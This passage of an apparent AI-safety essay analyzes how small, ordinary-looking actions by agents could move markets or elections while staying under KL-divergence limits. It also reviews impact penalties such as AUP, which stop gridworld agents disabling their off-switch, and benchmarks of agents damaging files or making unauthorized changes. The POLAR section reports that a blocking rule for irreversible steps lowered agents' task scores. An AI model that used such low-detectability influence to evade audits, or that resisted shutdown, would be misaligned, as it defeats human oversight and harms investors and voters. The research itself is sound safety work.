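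Traders could easily have checked the story. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* points out that the message never appeared on AP's news wire, the service that other media rely on. But checking takes time, and anyone who waited while others sold risked getting a worse price. Some traders blamed automated trading for both the fall and the rebound, according to Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. The speed makes this plausible, but it is only the traders' impression.

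The hackers could easily have aimed for this outcome, because anyone could guess that news of an attack on the president would push stocks down. They didn't need a model of the market or repeated corrections like those in the weather simulations. They couldn't control how long the effect lasted, which depended mostly on how soon AP denied the story.

### How far an order moves a price

Neither case shows that one ordinary order can move a market. Researchers have measured what large orders do to prices, and a simple rule describes the results well:

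price move ≈ Y × σ × √(Q/V)

Here Q is the size of the order, V is the number of shares that normally trade in a day, σ is the stock's typical daily price change and Y is a constant close to 1. This is the square-root law of price impact, which applies to orders that a trader splits into pieces and carries out gradually. The table uses Y = 1 and a stock that typically moves 2% and trades 10 million shares a day.

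| Order | Share of daily volume | Expected price move |
|---|---|---|
| 100 shares | 0.001% | 0.006% |
| 10,000 shares | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 100,000 shares | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 shares | 10% | 0.6% |

Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks*, surveyed the entire Tokyo Stock Exchange and found that the law holds strictly across stocks. If it held only on average, small orders could still have large effects in a few stocks.

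Under the square-root law, an order a hundred times smaller has a tenth of the effect, so small orders move the price more per share than large ones do. But a small order's total effect is still tiny. The law implies that moving this stock by 10% would take 25 days' worth of trading. The formula isn't reliable that far outside its usual range, but the figure gives a rough idea of how hard it is to move a price a long way by trading alone.

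Small changes can still add up, as they did for the insulin agent. Suppose a trusted trading program places 10,000 orders of 100 shares in this stock, buying or selling with equal probability. An agent that buys 51% of the time is 0.0002 nats from it per order and 2 nats in total. On average the agent buys 20,000 more shares than it sells, which raises the price by about 0.09% under the square-root law. An observer would struggle to notice this agent, but its effect on the price is also small.

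False news was far more powerful. If the law applied to the whole market and a typical daily move were 1%, pushing the market down by 1% would take selling about equal to a full day's trading volume. The hackers caused that drop with one message because other people reacted by selling.

Knight's trading moved some prices much further than the table would suggest, partly because Knight sent so many orders and sent them so quickly. When orders are spread out over time, other traders can come forward with new offers. Knight's program probably used up the offers at each price faster than new ones appeared.

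### Fragile markets

A small order is more likely to cause a large fall when few others are trading. In the example above, selling 100,000 shares lowers the price by about 0.2% on a normal day. If trading fell to a hundredth of its usual volume, the same order would lower the price by 2%, and probably more, since prices also tend to become more volatile at such times.

Automatic reactions can amplify the effect further. Suppose that for every 1% the price falls, programs that sell into falling markets push it down by a further fraction f of 1%. These sales trigger more sales, and so on. The total fall is then

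first fall × (1 + f + f² + …) = first fall / (1 − f)

With f = 0.5, an initial fall of 0.2% becomes 0.4%. With f = 0.9 it becomes 2%, and with f = 0.99 it becomes 20%. If f reaches 1, the fall continues until something else stops it, such as buyers who think the price is a bargain.

An agent that wanted to exploit this would need to know f quite precisely. Raising f from 0.98 to 0.99 turns a 10% crash into a 20% one, and f changes as traders grow nervous or run out of stock to sell. A market is therefore both easiest to crash and hardest to predict when f is close to 1. The direction of the price move is easier to predict than its size, though, and that may be enough for an agent that only wants a crash.

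A limit on distance offers little protection here. If a trusted trader would have sold during those minutes half the time, an agent that always sells adds only 0.69 nats, as in a chaotic system that could easily go either way. However, a market in which one routine sale causes a crash would probably crash anyway within the next few hundred routine sales by other people, so the agent mostly changes when the crash happens. It makes a crash more likely only if the danger would otherwise have passed before someone else's sale triggered one.

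An agent might also create the fragile conditions it needs. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presents research on how well-informed AI traders could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. These investors react predictably, so a manipulator has to forecast only their behavior rather than the whole market's.

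### Many agents with the same habits

The calculations so far compare one agent with one reference. Financial regulators worry more about many agents doing the same thing at once, and a limit on each agent's distance from the reference can miss this completely.

Suppose 100 firms trade in a market, and each sells with 10% probability after a certain kind of bad news. If they decide independently, about ten sell, and almost never more than 30. Now suppose all 100 adopt the same AI model, which also sells with 10% probability but gives every firm the same answer. Usually nobody sells, but one time in ten all 100 sell together.

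Each firm on its own behaves exactly as before, so its KL divergence, total variation distance and chi-squared divergence from its old policy are all zero. But the joint behavior of all 100 firms has changed, with a KL divergence of about 32 nats from the old joint behavior. The guarantee that outcomes differ no more than actions do still holds for the group. Nobody can apply it to one firm at a time, because it requires the rest of the world to respond as before, and for each firm the rest of the world includes the other 99.

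The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* noted in April 2025 that firms' collective behavior can threaten the financial system even when each firm manages its own risks well. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that traders who rely on a few AI models with overlapping training data could react alike to new information. He added that a shared flaw or manipulated inputs could then disrupt markets more widely. A false report like the one in 2013 would be one such input.

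Barr's other example was bank deposits. An AI agent that looks after someone's savings might move them when another bank pays more interest or when the current one shows signs of strain. A careful person might do the same, and a single transfer harms nobody. But if thousands of agents notice the same signs in the same minute, the bank faces a run, even though each agent is doing what its customer wants. The bank would also have much less time to respond than if customers were moving the money themselves.

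Some officials also worry about deliberate harm. In early 2025, Barr suggested that AI agents instructed to maximize profit might converge on coordinated market manipulation (The National, 2025). Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, raised a similar possibility of collusion in November 2026 (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

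These warnings are mostly about the future. Algorithms already carry out much of the trading in large markets (Adrian, 2026), but few of them are AI agents that choose their own strategies. In the June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a senior Bank of England official, said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. In a survey of UK financial firms reported in *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026), 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2% had given agents broad autonomy.

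In the Federal Reserve's latest survey of its market contacts, 87% named AI as a risk to the financial system, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). But their worries included cyberattacks, complex AI-related financing and a slowdown in AI earnings that could set off a broad fall in the stock market, so the figure is weak evidence about the risks of trading agents.

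There is also some evidence that AI could make markets calmer. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, had language models take part in versions of classic laboratory experiments on investment. The models followed the herd less than human participants had. This is reassuring about panics, in which investors copy each other, but less so about the danger Barr described, because 100 copies of one model can reach the same decision without observing each other.

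The Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios (BIS, 2026). Breeden explained that one aim is to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Such an experiment could measure how similarly agents behave, which no test of a single agent can do.

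### Limits on orders, positions and losses

Finance has long had limits that ignore whether trading looks normal and count what is at stake. The most relevant one for Knight was the SEC's market access rule, which dates from 2010. It requires firms with direct access to US exchanges to have controls that

- block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit;
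- block orders that are obviously wrong in price or size, or that look like duplicates.

The firm must also review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. For all of this, the firm only has to decide how much it can afford to have at risk. It doesn't need a reference policy or an estimate of probabilities.

The rule had applied to Knight for about a year when the accident happened, and Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm satisfied it. The unwanted positions built up in an account that had a suitable limit, $2 million, but the limit was not connected to the program that sent the orders. The positions reached $6.65 billion in total, more than 3,000 times the limit.

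At that average rate, trading would have hit the $2 million limit within a second. If the loss had stayed in proportion to the positions, it would have been about $140,000. This calculation is the best evidence in the case that a limit on consequences can work better than a limit on distance, but it is hypothetical because the control didn't operate. A strict limit on that account might also have interrupted legitimate trading, since the account held positions from several sources.

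Knight's other safeguards failed for different reasons:

- A cap on the price of each order did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. It also allowed any price within 9.5% of the market.
- The firm's main risk monitor relied on people to watch it. It didn't display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.
- Staff had no instructions about when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair it while it was still trading.

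Another trading group at Knight had strategies that shut down automatically when they hit a limit on profit and loss, so the company knew how to build such a control but had not put one where it was needed. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but, the SEC found, did not consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders. It eventually paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

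A limit's effect also depends on which quantity it caps. Knight's purchases and short sales nearly cancelled out, so its net position was only about $350 million, and a $500 million limit on the net position would have allowed all of the trades. A limit on losses takes effect only after a loss appears, which can be late if prices are slow to turn against the firm.

Position limits would not have prevented the fall that followed the false AP report, because the hackers could cause it without owning or selling anything. Such limits also do not prevent many firms from selling at the same time, each within its own limit. They can deepen a fall if lower prices push several firms past their limits together and force them to sell.

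Circuit breakers are meant for these market-wide falls. They pause trading once prices have moved by a set amount, whatever the cause. For most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 halts all US stock trading for 15 minutes. The fall in April 2013 was about 1%, far below this threshold. A 15-minute pause would have given AP's denial time to reach everyone, but the market recovered without one.

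That recovery shows why it is hard to prove that circuit breakers work, since prices that rise after a halt might have risen anyway. A halt can also backfire if traders rush to sell before it begins. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days, two of which it had cut short. A pause helps only if someone uses it to learn something. If 100 copies of one model have misread the news, they will misread it again when trading resumes unless a person steps in or better information arrives.

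A kill switch, which cuts off a trading system entirely, would have saved Knight most of its loss if someone had used one in the first minute. But it leaves the firm holding whatever it has already bought, and it requires either an automatic trigger or a person willing to stop a profitable business on incomplete information. Breeden doubts that people can realistically approve everything AI agents do. She suggested that the simulations with the BIS could also explore whether the whole market needs guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches in case faulty AI models cause a crash.

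## Ballot layouts, message wording and AI persuasion

The false report about the White House moved markets because readers reacted to it. Election results also depend on people's reactions, and in 2000 the arrangement of names on one county's ballot probably decided who became US president.

### The butterfly ballot

Theresa LePore, who ran elections in Palm Beach County, Florida, split the presidential candidates' names over two facing pages, reportedly because she wanted larger type. A single column of punch holes ran between the pages, and the holes belonged alternately to the left and right pages. George W. Bush was first on the left and had the first hole. Al Gore was second on the left, but the second hole belonged to Pat Buchanan, a minor candidate at the top of the right page. A Gore voter who read only the left page could easily punch Buchanan's hole, while a Bush voter who read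 only that page would still vote for Bush.

Buchanan received 3,411 votes in the county. Wand, Shotts and colleagues (2001), in *The Butterfly Did It*, used several comparisons to estimate how many were mistakes:

- **Counties.** Past votes and demographics predicted only 438 votes for Buchanan. Of the 3,053 US counties in the main analysis, none had a more anomalous excess.
- **Types of ballot.** Absentee ballots didn't use the two-page layout. Buchanan won 0.85% of the county's election-day votes but only 0.22% of its absentee votes. No other Florida county had a significant difference between the two.
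- **Individual voters.** Among people who chose the Democratic candidate for the Senate, 10.2 in 1,000 voted for Buchanan on election day, compared with 1.7 in 1,000 absentee voters.

From the individual ballots, Wand and colleagues estimated that about 2,300 Democratic voters chose Buchanan by mistake and that at least 2,000 of them would otherwise have voted for Gore. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, which gave him the presidency. The researchers had been unpaid expert witnesses in a lawsuit over the ballot. Absentee voters may differ from other voters, but that could explain Buchanan's extra votes only if the difference existed in Palm Beach County and nowhere else in Florida.

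The layout had a weak effect on each voter. Fewer than one in 100 Democratic voters made the mistake, and 2,000 votes is 0.034% of the 5.8 million cast for Bush and Gore in Florida. Those votes mattered because the margin was 0.009%. A far worse error in Jasper County, South Carolina, went almost unnoticed. One precinct with a faulty voting machine recorded 239 votes for Buchanan, 111 for Ralph Nader and one each for Gore and Bush. Bush won that state by 220,376 votes, so the error couldn't have affected the result.

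In a near-tie, many other small choices also decide the outcome. When the *Miami Herald* inspected Florida's disputed ballots, Gore won by up to 332 votes under some standards for counting incomplete marks, and Bush won by up to 407 under others.

The distance from ordinary behavior was probably moderate. Of Florida's 67 counties, only Palm Beach used this layout. If one election supervisor in 67 would choose it, an agent that always chose it would add 4.2 nats. More than 387,000 people voted with it, but the agent would add this distance only once, because copying a decision multiplies its effect without adding to its distance.

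Someone who studied the ballot could have predicted which candidate it would hurt, but not that 2,000 votes would be enough to change the result. A forecaster who considered Florida a toss-up, with a standard deviation of three percentage points for the margin, would have estimated about a 0.5% chance that losing 2,000 votes made Gore lose the state. A saboteur would therefore have needed either luck or a way to influence many elections at once.

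A trial could have exposed the flaw. Among 500 Democratic voters who tried out the ballot and then said whom they meant to choose, about four would have picked Buchanan by mistake.

### Small changes in wording

The butterfly ballot had its effect by confusing voters, whereas changes in wording usually have to persuade or remind people. There is good evidence on how large the effects of such changes are. A nudge is a small change in how someone presents a choice, such as a clearer letter about an unpaid bill. Several governments have set up "nudge units" to design and test nudges.

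*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) collected 126 randomized trials with 23 million participants, including every trial run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals.

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of this gap to selective publication, which distorts results more when trials are small. Suppose a nudge has a true effect of 1.4 points, but researchers test it in trials so small that the standard error is 4 points. A result must reach about 7.8 points to be statistically significant. About one trial in 20 will reach that by chance, and if journals publish only those trials, the average published effect will be about 9.5 points. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the kinds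 of nudges tested.

Published studies therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of small changes in wording. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) also describes inconsistent results across trials and growing doubts about whether such interventions can produce meaningful change. The 1.4-point effect came from messages that specialists had designed to work, so an arbitrary edit would probably do less. But 1.4 points is still 14,000 people for every million letters. As with the ballot, the sender chooses the wording once, however many people receive it.

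### Conversations designed to persuade

A chatbot can be more persuasive than a letter because it can answer objections. The largest experiments on chatbot persuasion are in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). The researchers collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 UK adults, who rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models and then rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

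On average, the conversations lasted nine minutes and moved opinions by 9.4 points. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. The table shows how much various changes added.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.5 |
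| Picking the most persuasive of 12 candidate replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of 12 or 20 replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |
| Training open models on successful conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |

The more persuasive models and prompts generally produced more factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinions by 15.9 points. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

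The false claims seem to be a side effect. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Picking replies only by their predicted persuasiveness lowered accuracy by about two percentage points in open models. This is a mild version of the proxy-reward problem, since the method did not select for inaccuracy.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) studied voters before real elections. More than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a model that favored either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. The share of participants who said they would vote for the model's candidate rose by less, 2.1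 percentage points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump.

Lin and colleagues found larger effects in Canada, where the share of participants intending to vote for Mark Carney rose by 5.0 points after a conversation with a model that supported him. A model supporting his rival, Pierre Poilievre, raised Poilievre's share by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 points when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence. In Poland, a model supporting Trzaskowski also significantly raised the share of participants who planned to vote for him. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the model would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign.

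Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign advertising. On whether immigrants without legal status should pay lower in-state college tuition, conversations with four models from 2025 raised support by 20 percentage points on average, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. Telling a model to use information didn't always make it more persuasive, and it lowered GPT-4.1's average effect from 17 points to 13.

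Opinions are also an unreliable guide to behavior. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots tried to persuade 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions under their own names. The share who signed rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The models and prompts that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures. Factual arguments about the issue were among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

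Much of the effect on opinions fades. In the *Science* experiments, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, contacted their participants again after five to ten months, an initial effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. Conversations with a chatbot would therefore influence an election most if they took place shortly before people voted.

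### How ordinary is persuasive text?

None of these researchers measured the distance between persuasive text and ordinary text. The closest evidence comes from the 2026 contest between AI and human experts. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to research the issues in advance. AI models still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

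The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against the AI. The models therefore beat the debaters with replies that anyone could tell apart from a person's.

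But long replies are normal for a chatbot. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote 614 to 757 words in a typical conversation and the participant wrote 68. If the reference policy is a chatbot instead of a person, length alone may add very little distance.

The model restricted to text of ordinary human length was as persuasive as the trained debaters, who moved opinions by 9.7 points. For a chatbot that normally gives balanced answers, arguing for one side at all is probably a much larger departure than any choice of words. A person might notice this immediately in one conversation, but could easily miss it if the chatbot did so only occasionally.

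Picking the most persuasive of 12 replies is the only method in the *Science* experiments with a simple upper limit on distance. It is a form of best-of-N sampling, so it makes no reply more than 12 times as likely as before. The KL divergence is at most ln 12 − 11/12, or about 1.6 nats, per reply and about 11 nats over a conversation with seven replies. The density ratio for the whole conversation could be as high as 12⁷, or about 36 million.

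Each reply would still look ordinary, because the unmodified model wrote it as one of 12 attempts. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a change can look small and still make a model more persuasive. But the gain was modest, at 2.3 points for open models and 0.6 for commercial ones, and the unmodified models were already trying to persuade.

### A tenth of a percentage point

Suppose an AI assistant makes each voter who uses it 0.1 percentage points more likely to vote for one candidate and 0.1 points less likely to vote for the main rival. This figure is made up, and is about a twentieth of the immediate effect that Lin and colleagues found for Harris. Each switched vote changes the margin by two votes. The table shows how many voters would need to use the assistant, on average, to overturn different margins, for this effect and for an effect of 2 points.

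| Margin | Votes that must switch | Voters needed at 0.1 points | Voters needed at 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 537 (Florida, 2000) | 269 | 269,000 | 13,450 |
| 10,000 | 5,001 | 5 million | 250,000 |
| 220,376 (South Carolina, 2000) | 110,189 | 110 million | 5.5 million |

South Carolina had about 4 million residents in 2000, so neither effect could have changed its result. In Florida, the assistant would have needed to reach only about one in 22 Bush or Gore voters to change the result.

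The distance depends on how the assistant produces the effect. Suppose it argues for the candidate in one conversation out of 20, each such conversation moves the vote by 2 points, and the reference policy argues for the candidate in one conversation out of 1,000. The KL divergence is then about 0.15 nats per conversation, or about 40,000 nats over 269,000 conversations. If a limit of 10 nats applied to all conversations together, the assistant would reach it after about 70 conversations. But the KL penalties developers use in training apply to each answer or average over prompts, so they could allow a small distance in each conversation.

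As with the trading firms that share one AI model, a guarantee for each conversation is not very useful. The total variation for one conversation is about 0.05, so it can raise a voter's probability of choosing the candidate by at most about five percentage points, but the harm depends on the combined votes of hundreds of thousands of people.

### Aiming at an election

An agent could easily choose the direction of its influence. Lin and colleagues' models moved voters toward whichever candidate the researchers assigned. Tailoring arguments to individuals seems to matter much less. It added only 0.4 points in the *Science* experiments, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

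The agent would find it much harder to know in advance which elections will be close enough for a small effect to change the winner, but it wouldn't need to know if it could talk to voters everywhere. Suppose 30 elections are toss-ups, and the forecast margin in each has a standard deviation of three points. Raising every voter's chance of choosing the agent's preferred candidate by 0.1 percentage points shifts each margin by 0.2 points, which has about a 2.7% chance of changing the winner. On average, the agent would change 0.8 of the 30 results. A controller needs good forecasts to steer a chaotic system with small changes, but here the agent can partly make up for poor forecasts by reaching voters in many elections.

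Reaching so many voters is a serious obstacle for a political campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues paid the participants in their petition experiments to talk to the chatbot, so they suggest that getting people to engage may be the main bottleneck. A widely used assistant already has an audience, since hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. But few of them are likely to debate a policy for 14 minutes, as the typical participant in the contest with the debaters did. Rival campaigns and other chatbots would also push voters in different directions.

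### Detecting a small effect

An effect of 0.1 points would be nearly impossible to find by studying voters. Even in a randomized experiment, researchers would need about 4 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it in a choice between two equally popular candidates. Because votes are secret, researchers would also have to rely on what people said about their votes. Measuring opinions before and after a conversation requires fewer people, but the *Science* experiments' estimate for tailored arguments had a margin of error of about 0.2 points. Detecting an effect of 0.1 points would take roughly nine times as much data as those experiments collected.

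The assistant's text would be much easier to check. If the assistant argued for a candidate in one conversation out of 20, an auditor who read 100 random political conversations would expect to find five cases, compared with 0.1 under the reference policy. As distance accumulates over many conversations, small changes can add up to a large effect, but an auditor who examines those conversations together also has more evidence.

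A slight slant in every conversation would be harder to spot. Suppose the assistant has two equally common ways to describe a candidate's plan and picks the more favorable one 55% of the time instead of 50%. The distance is only 0.005 nats per conversation, and no single answer would look suspicious. But in 2,000 answers, an auditor would expect 1,100 favorable descriptions instead of 1,000, a difference of about 4.5 standard deviations. The auditor could collect these answers by questioning the assistant, without involving voters. Nobody knows whether such a slant would move votes by even 0.1 points.

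Users are less likely than auditors to notice. In the contest with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether participants felt their partner had lied. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports, however, that ChatGPT was worse at correcting misconceptions about economics when people saw it as politically biased. Staying close to its normal, neutral style could therefore help an assistant influence voters.

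An auditor who compares the assistant only with its reference policy would also miss any slant the two share, such as describing one party more favorably.

Limiting the consequences directly would be difficult too. A designer could cap how far a conversation may move a user's opinion, but accurate information also changes opinions, so the cap would penalize an assistant for correcting a mistake. The cap would also have to be extremely tight to rule out an average effect of 0.1 points. A limit on length and speed is easier to enforce. It removed the models' advantage over expert debaters, but a model under that limit still moved opinions by almost 10 points.

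## Limiting consequences instead of distance

A limit can restrict what an agent changes, however ordinary its actions look. Examples are a cap on how far a chatbot may move a user's opinion and a limit on a trading firm's positions. Designers can write such limits by hand if they know which outcome to prevent. Impact measures are meant to work without that knowledge by penalizing large changes of many kinds.

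### States an agent can no longer reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state the world would otherwise be in, d measures how far the current state departs from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. An agent making omelettes can still break eggs, because the reward outweighs the penalty, but it has reason not to break a vase just to save a few steps.

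Their measure of departure is relative reachability:

d = (1/number of states) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

The sum runs over all states s. R(x, s) is 1 if the agent can get from state x to state s and 0 if it can't. The penalty is therefore the average loss of reachability. Another version gives less credit to states that take longer to reach.

A made-up gridworld with two rows and three columns shows how this works. A robot starts in the top left cell and has to reach the top right, with a vase in the cell between them. The direct route takes two moves and breaks the vase, while the detour along the bottom row takes four. This world has 11 states, five with the vase intact and the robot in one of the other cells, and six with the vase broken. At the start the robot can reach all 11. Once it breaks the vase it can reach only six, so d is 5/11, or 0.45. On the detour d stays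 at zero. If the goal earns 10 points, each move subtracts 1 and the penalty applies once, the direct route earns 8 − 0.45β and the detour earns 6. The robot therefore takes the detour if β is above 4.4, even though its reward has no term specifically for the vase.

A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next 99. Relative reachability does better, but its penalty isn't proportional to the damage. In a room of 100 vases, each broken vase halves the number of states the agent can reach. The first adds about 0.5 to the penalty, the second 0.25, and the last 90 together less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, but then someone has to specify those states. Their exact method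 also compares every pair of states, which isn't practical beyond gridworlds.

### Goals an agent can no longer achieve

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, looks at goals instead of states. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the penalty for taking action a in state s:

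penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal. The agent maximizes its task reward minus λ × penalty/scale, where the scale is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, do nothing). In the vase world, suppose the auxiliary goals are these three: reaching the bottom left cell, standing in the top middle cell and photographing the intact vase. Ignoring delays, the robot can achieve any of them at the start. Breaking the vase rules out the photograph, so penalty/scale is 1/3.

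The hope is that an agent that can still achieve many arbitrary goals can also achieve the one its designers intended. Turner tested this in five gridworlds and found that five auxiliary goals, each assigning random rewards to states, were enough.

AUP also penalizes increases in what the agent can achieve, which discourages it from disabling its off-switch. An agent that is off can't achieve anything, so one that is about to be switched off can achieve much more if it disables the switch. In Turner's tests, the full method left the switch alone, but a version that penalized only decreases disabled it.

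A version that looked only one step ahead also disabled the switch. It compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step, after which the agent could still disable it. For an auxiliary goal of staying switched on, this comparison gives a difference of 1, while comparing with an actual shutdown gives 250. Measuring impact one step at a time can therefore miss a large change, as per-step distance can.

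### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) calls side effects a large and unsolved problem and presents a video game for measuring progress on it. The game is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules determine which cells on a grid live or die and can produce chaotic patterns. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli trained agents in SafeLife to add gray cells or remove red ones. The reward ignored green cells, and the researchers counted damage to them as a side effect.

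AUP used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from 100,000 steps of random exploration. The table compares AUP with an agent that had no penalty. The last column describes an agent penalized for any change from the starting state.

| Task | AUP's side effects | AUP's reward | Plain penalty on change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add cells, few green cells | 27.8% of unpenalized | Higher | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
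| Add cells, many green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About equal | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Add cells, new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher | Usually no reward at all |

AUP clearly reduced side effects, and in two tasks the agent also earned more reward. But it left most of the damage in two of the four tasks, and raising λ far enough made the agent stop moving. Using a random auxiliary goal and skipping the exploration step helped substantially only in the last task. The agents could still do damage during training. They were small networks that learned a game by trial and error, so we can infer little from the results about an agent that can look for ways around the penalty.

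### Side effects of language-model agents

Nobody can list every state a computer could be in, so research on language-model agents has used cruder measures, such as tests written for specific harms. In one example from *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a script that adds one file's text to another and doesn't add it again if run twice. The agent meets this condition by emptying the first file, which the user never asked it to change.

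Chen and colleagues collected 150 such tasks. On average, leading agents completed 95% of them, but only 37% without causing the harm. The researchers had reworded ordinary tasks until an agent both succeeded and did damage, so these rates aren't typical. But they show that checking only whether a task is finished can miss most of the damage.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) instead measures whether agents make changes the user hadn't authorized. Eleven models handled 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. They made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. Many of these involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked first. Excluding those cases, the rate among successful runs was 4.1%. The benchmark doesn't measure severity, so it counts a needless comment on a ticket and a message to the wrong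 customer as the same kind of failure.

Reversibility is closer to what Krakovna and colleagues had in mind. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that developers can always roll back what an agent has read and concluded, but only some of what it has done to the world. Some tools already use this distinction. *Magentic-UI* (2025), for example, describes an assistant whose actions each carry one of three labels. It scrolls a page without asking, always asks before uploading a file, and has a language model decide whether to ask in uncertain cases such as clicking a button.

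Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for undoing an action exactly:

1. Someone recorded the earlier state in full.
2. The agent can restore it without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

They sorted 536 tools into five classes. About 62% were in the safest class, read-only tools, and 21% were in the riskiest, tools that disclose information to outsiders. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, likewise class sending an email as destructive, even though it deletes nothing, because the recipients will have read it.

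Such labels require judgment. When Sufi used AI assistance to review a sample of the 536 tools, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft labels, and most of the others were more cautious than the drafts. Labels alone also don't make an agent careful. Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models to ask before destructive actions, and the behavior carried over only partly to tools the models hadn't seen.

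Caution can also reduce task performance. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores a series of actions from 0 to 1 by how well the agent could reverse its least reversible step, and refuses any series below 0.8, so one irreversible step is enough to block a plan. This rule improved task scores in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and type of work. The strongest model's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on airline bookings and from 0.38 to 0.17 in retail. These scores count a refused refund as a failure whether or not the refusal prevented harm, so they measure the loss in task performance better than they measure the harm prevented.

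Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP itself. Several overseers, such as smaller language models, score each action the agent is considering. The penalty is

Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

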